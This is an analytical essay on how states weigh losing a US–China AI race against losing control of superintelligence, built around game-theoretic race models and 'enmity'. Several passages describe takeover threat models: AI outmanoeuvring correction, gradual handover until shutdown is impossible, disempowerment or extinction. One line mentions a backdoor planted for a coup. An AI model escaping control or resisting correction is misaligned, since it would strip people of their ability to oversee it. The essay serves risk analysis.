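# How bad is losing an AI race compared with losing control of superintelligence?

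## Winning, losing and losing control: the outcomes being compared

An AI race between states is a contest to be first to build superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writing about the race concerns the United States and China, and people worry about two different outcomes. A rival state may be first to build a superintelligence that obeys it, leaving everyone else to live on the rival's terms. Or someone, possibly the rival or the worried state itself, may build one that nobody can control. Hurrying makes defeat less likely but probably makes loss of control more likely, because safety work takes time. How hard a state should race therefore depends a good deal on how bad it thinks defeat would be compared with loss of control.

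### What the words mean

Superintelligence is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step could be short, because AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

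Politicians have recently made the term "superintelligence" less clear. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to call AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI". An official promise about SI may therefore concern systems that armies and companies already use.

Controlled AI is AI that does what its owner wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. The more common word is "aligned", but people use it in two senses. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe the alignment problem as that of getting a superintelligent AI to act in accordance with its operators' goals. On that definition, a Chinese system that faithfully carried out the Communist Party leadership's wishes would be aligned, and from Washington's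 point of view that is the system that makes losing the race frightening. Other people call an AI aligned only if it serves humanity as a whole. Someone who confuses the two senses will conclude that everybody is safe once engineers solve alignment, when solving it in the narrow sense only makes the owner safe from the AI. Rendall and colleagues think that states and leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's, which makes the narrow sense the one to plan around.

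The same question comes up inside the winning country. Amadori and colleagues mention "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI subverts every other authority in the state, including elected ones. Even if the United States won the race, power might therefore end up with a very small number of Americans. An engineer could prepare such a coup by hiding a backdoor in the system.

Loss of control means that a superintelligence acts on goals no human can correct. The results could range from lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, to extinction. The AI could cause this harm without hating anyone, for example by using up resources that people need. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways that control could be lost. Companies and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until switching it off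 would cut off people's livelihoods. Someone might deliberately release a capable AI without safeguards. Or automated AI research might advance faster than safety work, and if people run that research at full speed, Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as "highly likely and the default". The slow handover makes it hard to separate winning from losing control, since a country could win the race, keep its AI obedient for years, and still end up with the AI in charge.

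### Four outcomes, and war

With that caveat, a state (call it A) that faces one rival (B) has four outcomes to compare.

| Outcome for A | Who directs the superintelligence | Where A ends up | Where B ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A's leaders | Sets the terms | Subordination: must accept whatever terms A sets |
| A loses | B's leaders | Subordination | Sets the terms |
| Loss of control | Nobody | Disempowered or extinct | Disempowered or extinct |
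| Both hold back | No superintelligence exists | Roughly where it is now | Roughly where it is now |

One country's win is the other's loss, but losing control is the same outcome for both, whichever country's laboratory built the AI. Holding back is the least settled of the four outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective without verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Restraint may therefore only delay superintelligence, though the delay would be useful if researchers used it to learn how to control these systems.

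How bad the "A loses" outcome is depends on the size of B's lead. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", where a state can subdue its adversaries, say with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but can't prevent nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, the loser keeps considerable bargaining power, and "subordination" overstates what happens to it.

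The table has no row for war between the rivals, because war can break out on the way to any of these outcomes or before anyone has built a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues count it as one of three dangers of racing, alongside being overtaken and losing control, and describe several ways it might start. Faster military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt governments to automate nuclear decisions. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. A state that sees its rival's AI improving very fast may also decide it is better to fight now than later.

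They aren't sure that states would launch a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which was already a possible cause of war between the two countries. The risk of war is a reason not to race, whichever of the other outcomes a state fears most.

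### Two reasons to fear a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues give a state two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence project. The rival may succeed and control an AI that can threaten everyone else's survival, or the AI may escape its makers' control and threaten everyone, including the rival. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from secretly degrading its training runs to striking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction, and they think the great powers are already in this situation. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

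For a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival, it hardly matters which fear is stronger, since both are reasons to target the rival's data centres. The difference matters when the state decides what to do about its own project. If A's leaders mostly fear escape, their own laboratory could cause the disaster just as B's could, and they gain nothing by being first to build an AI that nobody controls. They have reason to want everybody to stop, themselves included, or, failing that, to give B their best safety techniques. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

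Now suppose A's leaders mostly fear defeat. They see their own project as protection and each month spent on safety as a month for B to catch up, so some chance of catastrophe starts to seem acceptable. (Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" here.) How large a chance they would accept depends on how bad defeat looks to them. Enmity expresses this on a scale from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where losing is as bad as catastrophe. A's hurry also increases the danger that B will be defeated and the danger that A's AI will escape, so even a B that would have preferred to stop everyone may end up hurrying.

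Some people deny that a state has to choose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, then give up part of it to improve safety when the dangerous period came. This could work if the lead is large and the leaders do give part of it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China might start a preventive war before the United States got too far ahead, and an American government would have to care enough about safety to slow down when it was close to winning. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much.

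### What experts expect

The pull of each fear depends on likelihood as well as on badness, and experts disagree enormously about likelihood. Amadori and colleagues sort their expectations into three doctrines. (Two of the four work at Conjecture, an AI company, and two at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, which is worth knowing when they describe views they oppose.)

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, some of them between 2026 and 2029, and expect the first state or company to build it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the leader's progress will compound, and even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader can then use the same abilities to develop weapons and neutralise its rivals' defences with little effort. They assume that the operators can keep the AI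 under control.

The extinction doctrine differs from the dominance doctrine on that last point and little else. Its adherents largely accept the fast timetable and the enormous power of the resulting systems. But they think researchers are not on track to solve alignment, even just to the operators, before somebody builds superintelligence, and that afterwards it will be too late because the AI could outmanoeuvre any attempt to correct it. Amadori and colleagues note that adherents of the dominance doctrine mostly agree that it would be too late by then. They are more hopeful that a method of control will arrive in time.

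The third view, the replacement doctrine, is a looser collection of positions. Its adherents expect AI to take over many or most human jobs but to leave sovereign states and the basic structure of the economy in place. They do not expect conquest by AI or human extinction. If they are right, losing the race is more like falling behind in an important industry, and avoiding that does not justify risking a catastrophe.

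People fit these categories only roughly. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many who hold the dominance doctrine also give catastrophe a substantial probability. The estimates of extinction risk they reproduce range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25% (including deliberate misuse) and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. Dan Hendrycks raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Estimates that vary this much are not a firm basis for policy, and they cover only what will happen, not how bad it would be. Someone can hold the dominance doctrine and still think extinction far worse than subordination, but less likely, so the taxonomy doesn't show how to rank the two.

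### The contest in late 2026

The United States is ahead, by a matter of months on most estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, puts the lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at about seven times China's, but doesn't say where the figures come from. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did well enough on one public ranking for Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) to suggest that the lead had collapsed. But government testers, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. While they compete, the two governments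 are also talking, and in September they agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to have a channel for reporting serious incidents. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced the agreement, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

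It is much less clear whether China is racing to superintelligence in particular. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not, at least in public, talk or behave like a country trying to get there first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing along other lines, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have good reason to hide. But if China isn't racing, American talk of a race could change that. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join one if the idea takes hold.

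## A scale for how bad losing is, and what it does to a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds first, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds being beaten. Enmity is the drop from winning to losing, divided by the drop from winning to catastrophe, so a state can have a high e without hating anyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as disaster.

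Because e is a ratio, governments can have the same e for different reasons. A government will have a low e if it expects a mild defeat, or if it expects a terrible defeat but thinks extinction ten times worse.

### Defeat as a gamble

One way to find a government's enmity is to imagine offering its leaders a choice between certain defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. They would presumably gamble if the chance of catastrophe were tiny and accept defeat if it were very high. Their enmity, e, is the chance of catastrophe at which they would consider the two options equally good.

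The same reasoning gives the break-even risk, the highest chance of catastrophe a state would accept to avoid losing. Suppose state A is certain to win if it races, but its rushed AI has a chance r of escaping control. Racing is then worth 1 − r to A. If A doesn't race, its rival B wins with an AI that B definitely controls, which is worth 1 − e to A. So A should race only if r is below e.

B's AI might escape too. If the chance of that is q, standing aside is worth only (1 − q)(1 − e), and A's limit rises to e + q − eq. With e at 0.1 and q at 0.15, the limit is 0.235. A government that considers defeat only a tenth as bad as catastrophe would therefore accept nearly a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, mostly because it thinks B's AI might escape. If e were 0, the limit would still be 0.15, so a government would race even if it didn't mind B winning, as long as it thought it was the more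 careful developer.

A may also race and lose. Suppose A has an even chance of winning, B would build a safe AI if left alone, and a race makes both sides careless, so that the chance of catastrophe is r whoever wins. If there is no catastrophe, A gets 1 if it wins and 1 − e if it loses, so racing is worth (1 − r)(1 − e/2). At e = 0.4, racing is worth 0.8(1 − r) and standing aside is worth 0.6, so the limit on r falls from 0.4 to 0.25. It falls only because the race makes B careless too. If B's AI stayed safe, the limit would still be 0.4, since A would run the risk only if it won.

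| Enmity | A wins for certain, B's AI is safe | A wins for certain, B's AI has a 15% risk | A wins half the time, and the race makes both AIs equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 23.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 49% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are A's break-even risks. At e = 1, defeat is as bad as catastrophe, so A would accept any risk short of certainty.

These sums leave out war, which Rendall and colleagues count as a separate danger of racing. If racing also brought a 5% chance of a war as bad as catastrophe, the 40% limit would drop to about 37%. The sums also assume that B goes ahead and wins whenever A stands aside. If A could get B to hold back too, A's alternative to racing would be better than defeat, so its limit would be lower.

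### Why a close race is dangerous

So far r has been a fixed number, but in a real race each side chooses how careful to be, and its choice depends on what the other side does. In a model of this by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability c, which stands for how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because no other team finishes its AI.

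Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, since the follower gets 1 − e if the leader's AI works. The follower overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to es > Δ.

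The highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, as in the paper.

Suppose the lead is 0.1. At e = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.25. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to 0.15, which would be worth 0.15 to it. Losing is worth the same amount (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15), so it has no reason to try. At e = 1, the leader's safety is only 0.1, because the follower would rather take almost any chance than lose. At e = 0.1, the leader can be completely safe. With the same technology and the same lead, the chance of disaster is zero at e = 0.1, 75% at e = 0.4 and 90% at e = 1, depending only on how much the teams mind losing.

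Most of the drop in the chance of disaster comes when enmity is already low. With a lead of 0.1, the chance stays above one half until enmity falls below 0.2, so in a race this close, making defeat somewhat less frightening helps only a little.

It also matters which team's enmity falls. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but in their derivation the follower's temptation to cut corners limits how safe the leader can be. If the two teams' values differed, the formula would use the follower's. A leader that would barely mind losing would therefore still have to cut corners if the team behind it were desperate to win.

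### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compare three situations. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, everybody knows everything. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
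|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. This surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who call the effect an information hazard. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak teams become careless about safety, even when enmity is low, because they can win only against a still weaker rival and so risk little. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, where enmity makes a large difference.

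This result about information has not held up well. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that in the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. When they added luck, more information often made the race safer, because teams that discovered they were far apart competed less hard. Letting teams know everyone's capabilities was more dangerous than letting them know only their own if a small lead was nearly decisive, but not otherwise. The paper also counts the losers' carelessness towards the danger, since a losing team's AI can do harm too. The more it counted, the more dangerous the race became.

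After both changes, enmity still raised the risk in every information scenario, and it had the largest effect when small leads were decisive and when the losers' safety mattered a lot.

More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, at µ = 1 and e = 1, the chances of disaster rise from 50%, 67% and 67% to 80%, 83% and 83%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ). Weak teams are then the reckless ones, and with many teams, the most capable one is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8.

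Economists who have modelled races between companies mostly agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. With three laboratories, it falls to 12% if going faster doesn't help anyone win. These percentages depend on an assumption that three racing laboratories would each put half of their computing power into research, so comparisons between them are more informative than the percentages themselves. Even so,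 two competitors are enough to produce most of the danger, which makes it less reassuring that there are only two superpowers.

### When states can only race or pause

A government is unlikely to set its safety level to exactly 0.25. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, therefore give each of two states only two options. A state can pause, which means taking full precautions (s = 1), or race, which means s = 0.85. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. They chose 15% partly because surveys have found that 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

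A safe win is worth 1, as before. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). W is smaller if the loser keeps some of the gains, which Bova and colleagues and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also allow for. Catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be as large as one likes. A state's expected payoff is

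chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C].

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is high, the outcome depends more on chance. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, so racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% for a state that was level with its rival.

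Each state has two thresholds. Let P be its chance of winning when both sides do the same thing. If its rival pauses, it will pause too when

C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it will pause alone when

C ≥ s × W × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

At parity P is 0.5, and the thresholds come out as follows:

| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 | W/(1 + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
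| A mutual pause is stable | C at least 1.59 | C at least 0.81 | at most 0.39 |
| Pausing alone pays | C at least 8.86 | C at least 5.91 | at most 0.10 |

The limit for pausing alone is so strict because a lone pause barely reduces the risk of catastrophe. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, since the reckless rival now usually wins. But when the rival has paused, racing would raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12%.

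In this model, W and C affect what a state does only through the ratio W/(1 + C). Adding 1 to both sides of either condition and rearranging leaves this ratio on one side and neither W nor C on the other. The ratio is enmity, e, because W is the drop from winning to losing and 1 + C is the drop from winning to catastrophe. States at parity can keep up a mutual pause if e is at most about 0.39, which means they think loss of control is at least 2.6 times as bad as defeat. Each would pause alone only if it thought loss of control was about ten times as bad as defeat.

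Roussel and colleagues present their large values of C as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, and as part of the reason they find new kinds of outcome. That seems to be a mistake, because any e below 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model already makes catastrophe worse than defeat. The new feature of Roussel and colleagues' model is the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

They call the kinds of outcome "worlds". Which one two states are in depends on their enmity and on the gap between them.

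| World | What happens | Enmity at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Below 0.10 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| Preemption | Both race | Above 0.39 |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur |

Subversion, in which one side races while the other pauses, requires a gap between the two sides. Suppose the front-runner would win 90% of the time if both sides did the same thing. It will pause even against a racing rival as long as its enmity is below about 0.51, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard will stay paused only if its own enmity is below about 0.21, since racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If both have an enmity of 0.4, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about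 5%, much better than the 15% they would face if both raced. But the front-runner's hawks would find this position very hard to defend at home.

These limits are rough because they depend on the model's assumed values. Doubling σ to 0.2 raises the parity limits from 0.39 to 0.57 and from 0.10 to 0.32, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, a mutual pause would be stable only up to an enmity of about 0.25.

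Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite opinion polls, open letters by scientists and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that people are more worried, but not whether they have come to think a catastrophe would be worse or only more likely, which are separate quantities in the model (C and 1 − s). It also doesn't show how fear of defeat has changed, and that fear could have grown just as fast.

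### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In the Preemption world at parity, both states would be better off if both paused, because they would keep the same even odds of winning and remove the 15% risk. Yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust world, neither wants to break a mutual pause, so the situation is a coordination game in which the only difficulty is convincing each side that the other will keep to the pause.

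Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find the same division with fewer moving parts. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that sticks to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

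(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is the larger. The gap A − B does the work of enmity here. If x is 0.2, A − B is 0.4, and c is read as the chance of a catastrophe whose cost is 1, restraint can last once acceleration adds a risk of more than about 12%. In this model a country never gains by being the only one to hold back, since its rival's haste already exposes it to the whole cost.

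Neither of these models includes a moratorium in the ordinary sense, where nobody builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both have paused, and Abraham and colleagues assume that one country is certain to build AGI. So a mutual "pause" or "baseline" is a careful race that somebody still loses.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models a race in which the present situation continues if both sides pause. A state considering breaking the pause therefore compares the present situation with a gamble between winning and doom. How bad losing would be doesn't affect its choice, because a state building alone can't lose to a rival that isn't building. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99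 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%.

That result makes enmity irrelevant only when each side is sure that the other has stopped. When a rival might be building in secret, it matters again how bad losing would be. Under the post's payoffs, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and whoever builds faces a 20% chance of doom. A state with an enmity of 0.1 should then keep to the pause as long as it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below 71%. That threshold falls to 56% at an enmity of 0.2 and to 38% at 0.4. So a state that fears defeat more needs better verification before it should stop, even though it would be just as happy with a pause that everyone observed.

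### Beliefs, repeated moves and the end of the scale

In all these models, both sides have the same view of the dangers, and in most they have the same enmity. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among their model's limitations, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to future work. In the simple gamble, if each government puts its own chance of losing control at 5% and its rival's at 15%, and each expects the other to go ahead, both will race even with an enmity of zero, though their estimates can't both be right. Mistakes about enmity can also cause a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with an e of 0.2 would be content with a mutual pause, but if it believes its rival's e is 0.5, it will expect the rival to race, and then its own best choice is to race too.

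In most of the models described so far, states also choose only once. In practice, governments can watch each other for years and change course. Abraham and colleagues add a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If AGI seems far off and steady development is more beneficial than an all-out contest, two countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are left to carry it out. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

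Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh take this further. They are about companies, though both say the results may apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader paces itself, waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pacing but doesn't rule out a race, even when it moves almost as fast as AI can. Pacing is harder if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival can react.

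In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, since whoever stops first knows that the other will then want to stop too. If the news travels slowly, or if each firm strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster strikes. Faster news doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

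This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information, but both can be true because they apply to different kinds of race. In a one-shot race, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners and no chance to negotiate or respond later. In a race that lasts years, a state needs to see what its rival is doing in order to answer restraint with restraint. The race between the United States and China seems closer to the longer kind, so their secrecy is probably dangerous on balance.

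*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. It paired up volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers found no difference in players' caution between the 60% and 90% maximums, though they had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was higher. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

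The rival's behaviour did predict players' choices. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development rose by about 80 to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. These findings were exploratory, and the risk fell on the player alone, whereas an escaped superintelligence would harm everyone. Still, if leaders are at all like the volunteers, they will pay less attention to the size of the risk than the break-even formulas assume, and more to what the other side has just done.

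The scale in these models stops at 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a team could hate its rival enough to prefer a disaster, but they don't consider enmities above 1. Roussel and colleagues' payoffs can't produce such an enmity, because W is never more than 1 and C is never negative. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gets nothing after a disaster and something positive otherwise, so surviving in second place is always better than a disaster. A government that preferred disaster to losing would fall outside all these models, and in the simple gamble it would choose to race even if disaster were certain.

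## How much a state could lose to a rival's AI

The race models use a single number, called enmity, for how bad losing is. In practice, coming second could mean anything from slower economic growth to conquest, and a government can't know its own enmity until it decides which of these to expect.

### Three degrees of defeat

In the mildest defeat, a state ends up with a smaller share of an economy that runs on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced chips may come to define a country's power, because a country with enough of them could use AI agents in place of a large skilled workforce. A state with fewer chips or worse models would have less tax revenue than it might have had, less influence abroad and probably some dependence on foreign AI. Its citizens would keep their government and laws and could still end up richer than they are now. The state would also have a good chance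 of catching up. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Thomas Edison's work on electricity did not change the balance of power, and that every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers, whoever built them first.

A worse defeat would leave the state militarily inferior, but its nuclear deterrent would still work. Hendrycks and colleagues call the winner's position in this case subnuclear dominance. "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", James Fearon's chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), describes what the loser would keep. North Korea, for example, has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them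 up.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the prize. It would probably win when its survival was at stake, but it might lose a disputed territory or have to abandon an ally. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. For the loser's citizens, such a defeat would mean living with the threat of blackouts and cyberattacks, though probably not with an occupying army. Their government could rebuild its forces if it caught up in AI, but would struggle to regain lost territory.

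A country without nuclear weapons has no such protection. Fearon says that before the nuclear age, a state like North Korea would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Japan and Germany would be in a similar position against a rival with subnuclear dominance, and would have to hope that the United States would risk nuclear war for them.

In the worst case, the winner has a strategic monopoly, and the loser has nothing left to bargain with. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the winner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The losing government would survive only while the winner allowed it to, and its citizens' property, freedom and lives would depend on the winner's choices. The loser couldn't recover by its own efforts, since the winner could stop it from rearming or building its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against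 racing to AGI*, think that defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner doesn't gain such a monopoly, because other countries could resist it jointly and might catch up in time.

### The argument for total defeat

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives one of the best-known arguments for expecting the worst in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). The argument's premises are that AI progress will become explosively fast, that the leader's military technology will then be good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and that the leader will be willing to use that technology.

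The intelligence explosion begins when AI can do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. They would also solve robotics, so factories could run without workers and the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, the leader could also use its AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects, which would widen the gap further.

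Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, and the American-led coalition did not greatly outnumber it. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition used guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, all of which Iraqi engineers could have understood.

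He expects AI to find a nuclear power's submarines and mobile launchers by analysing data from better sensors. Millions of mouse-sized drones could creep up on its nuclear forces and sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership wants, but he points to its mass surveillance, its detention of a million Uyghurs and its threats against Taiwan, and thinks anyone with so much power would find it hard not to use it.

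Defeat is total only if all three premises hold. For example, if AI progress explodes but nuclear deterrents survive, the losing state ends up weaker than its rival but is not conquered.

### How big a lead could get

If the loser makes the same advances as the winner some months later, the gap in technology is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed-up in research. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would give the winner the same 20 to 30 years' advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, and at a tenfold speed-up that is about six years of progress. Research would have to speed up about 34-fold for a seven-month lead to equal 20 years.

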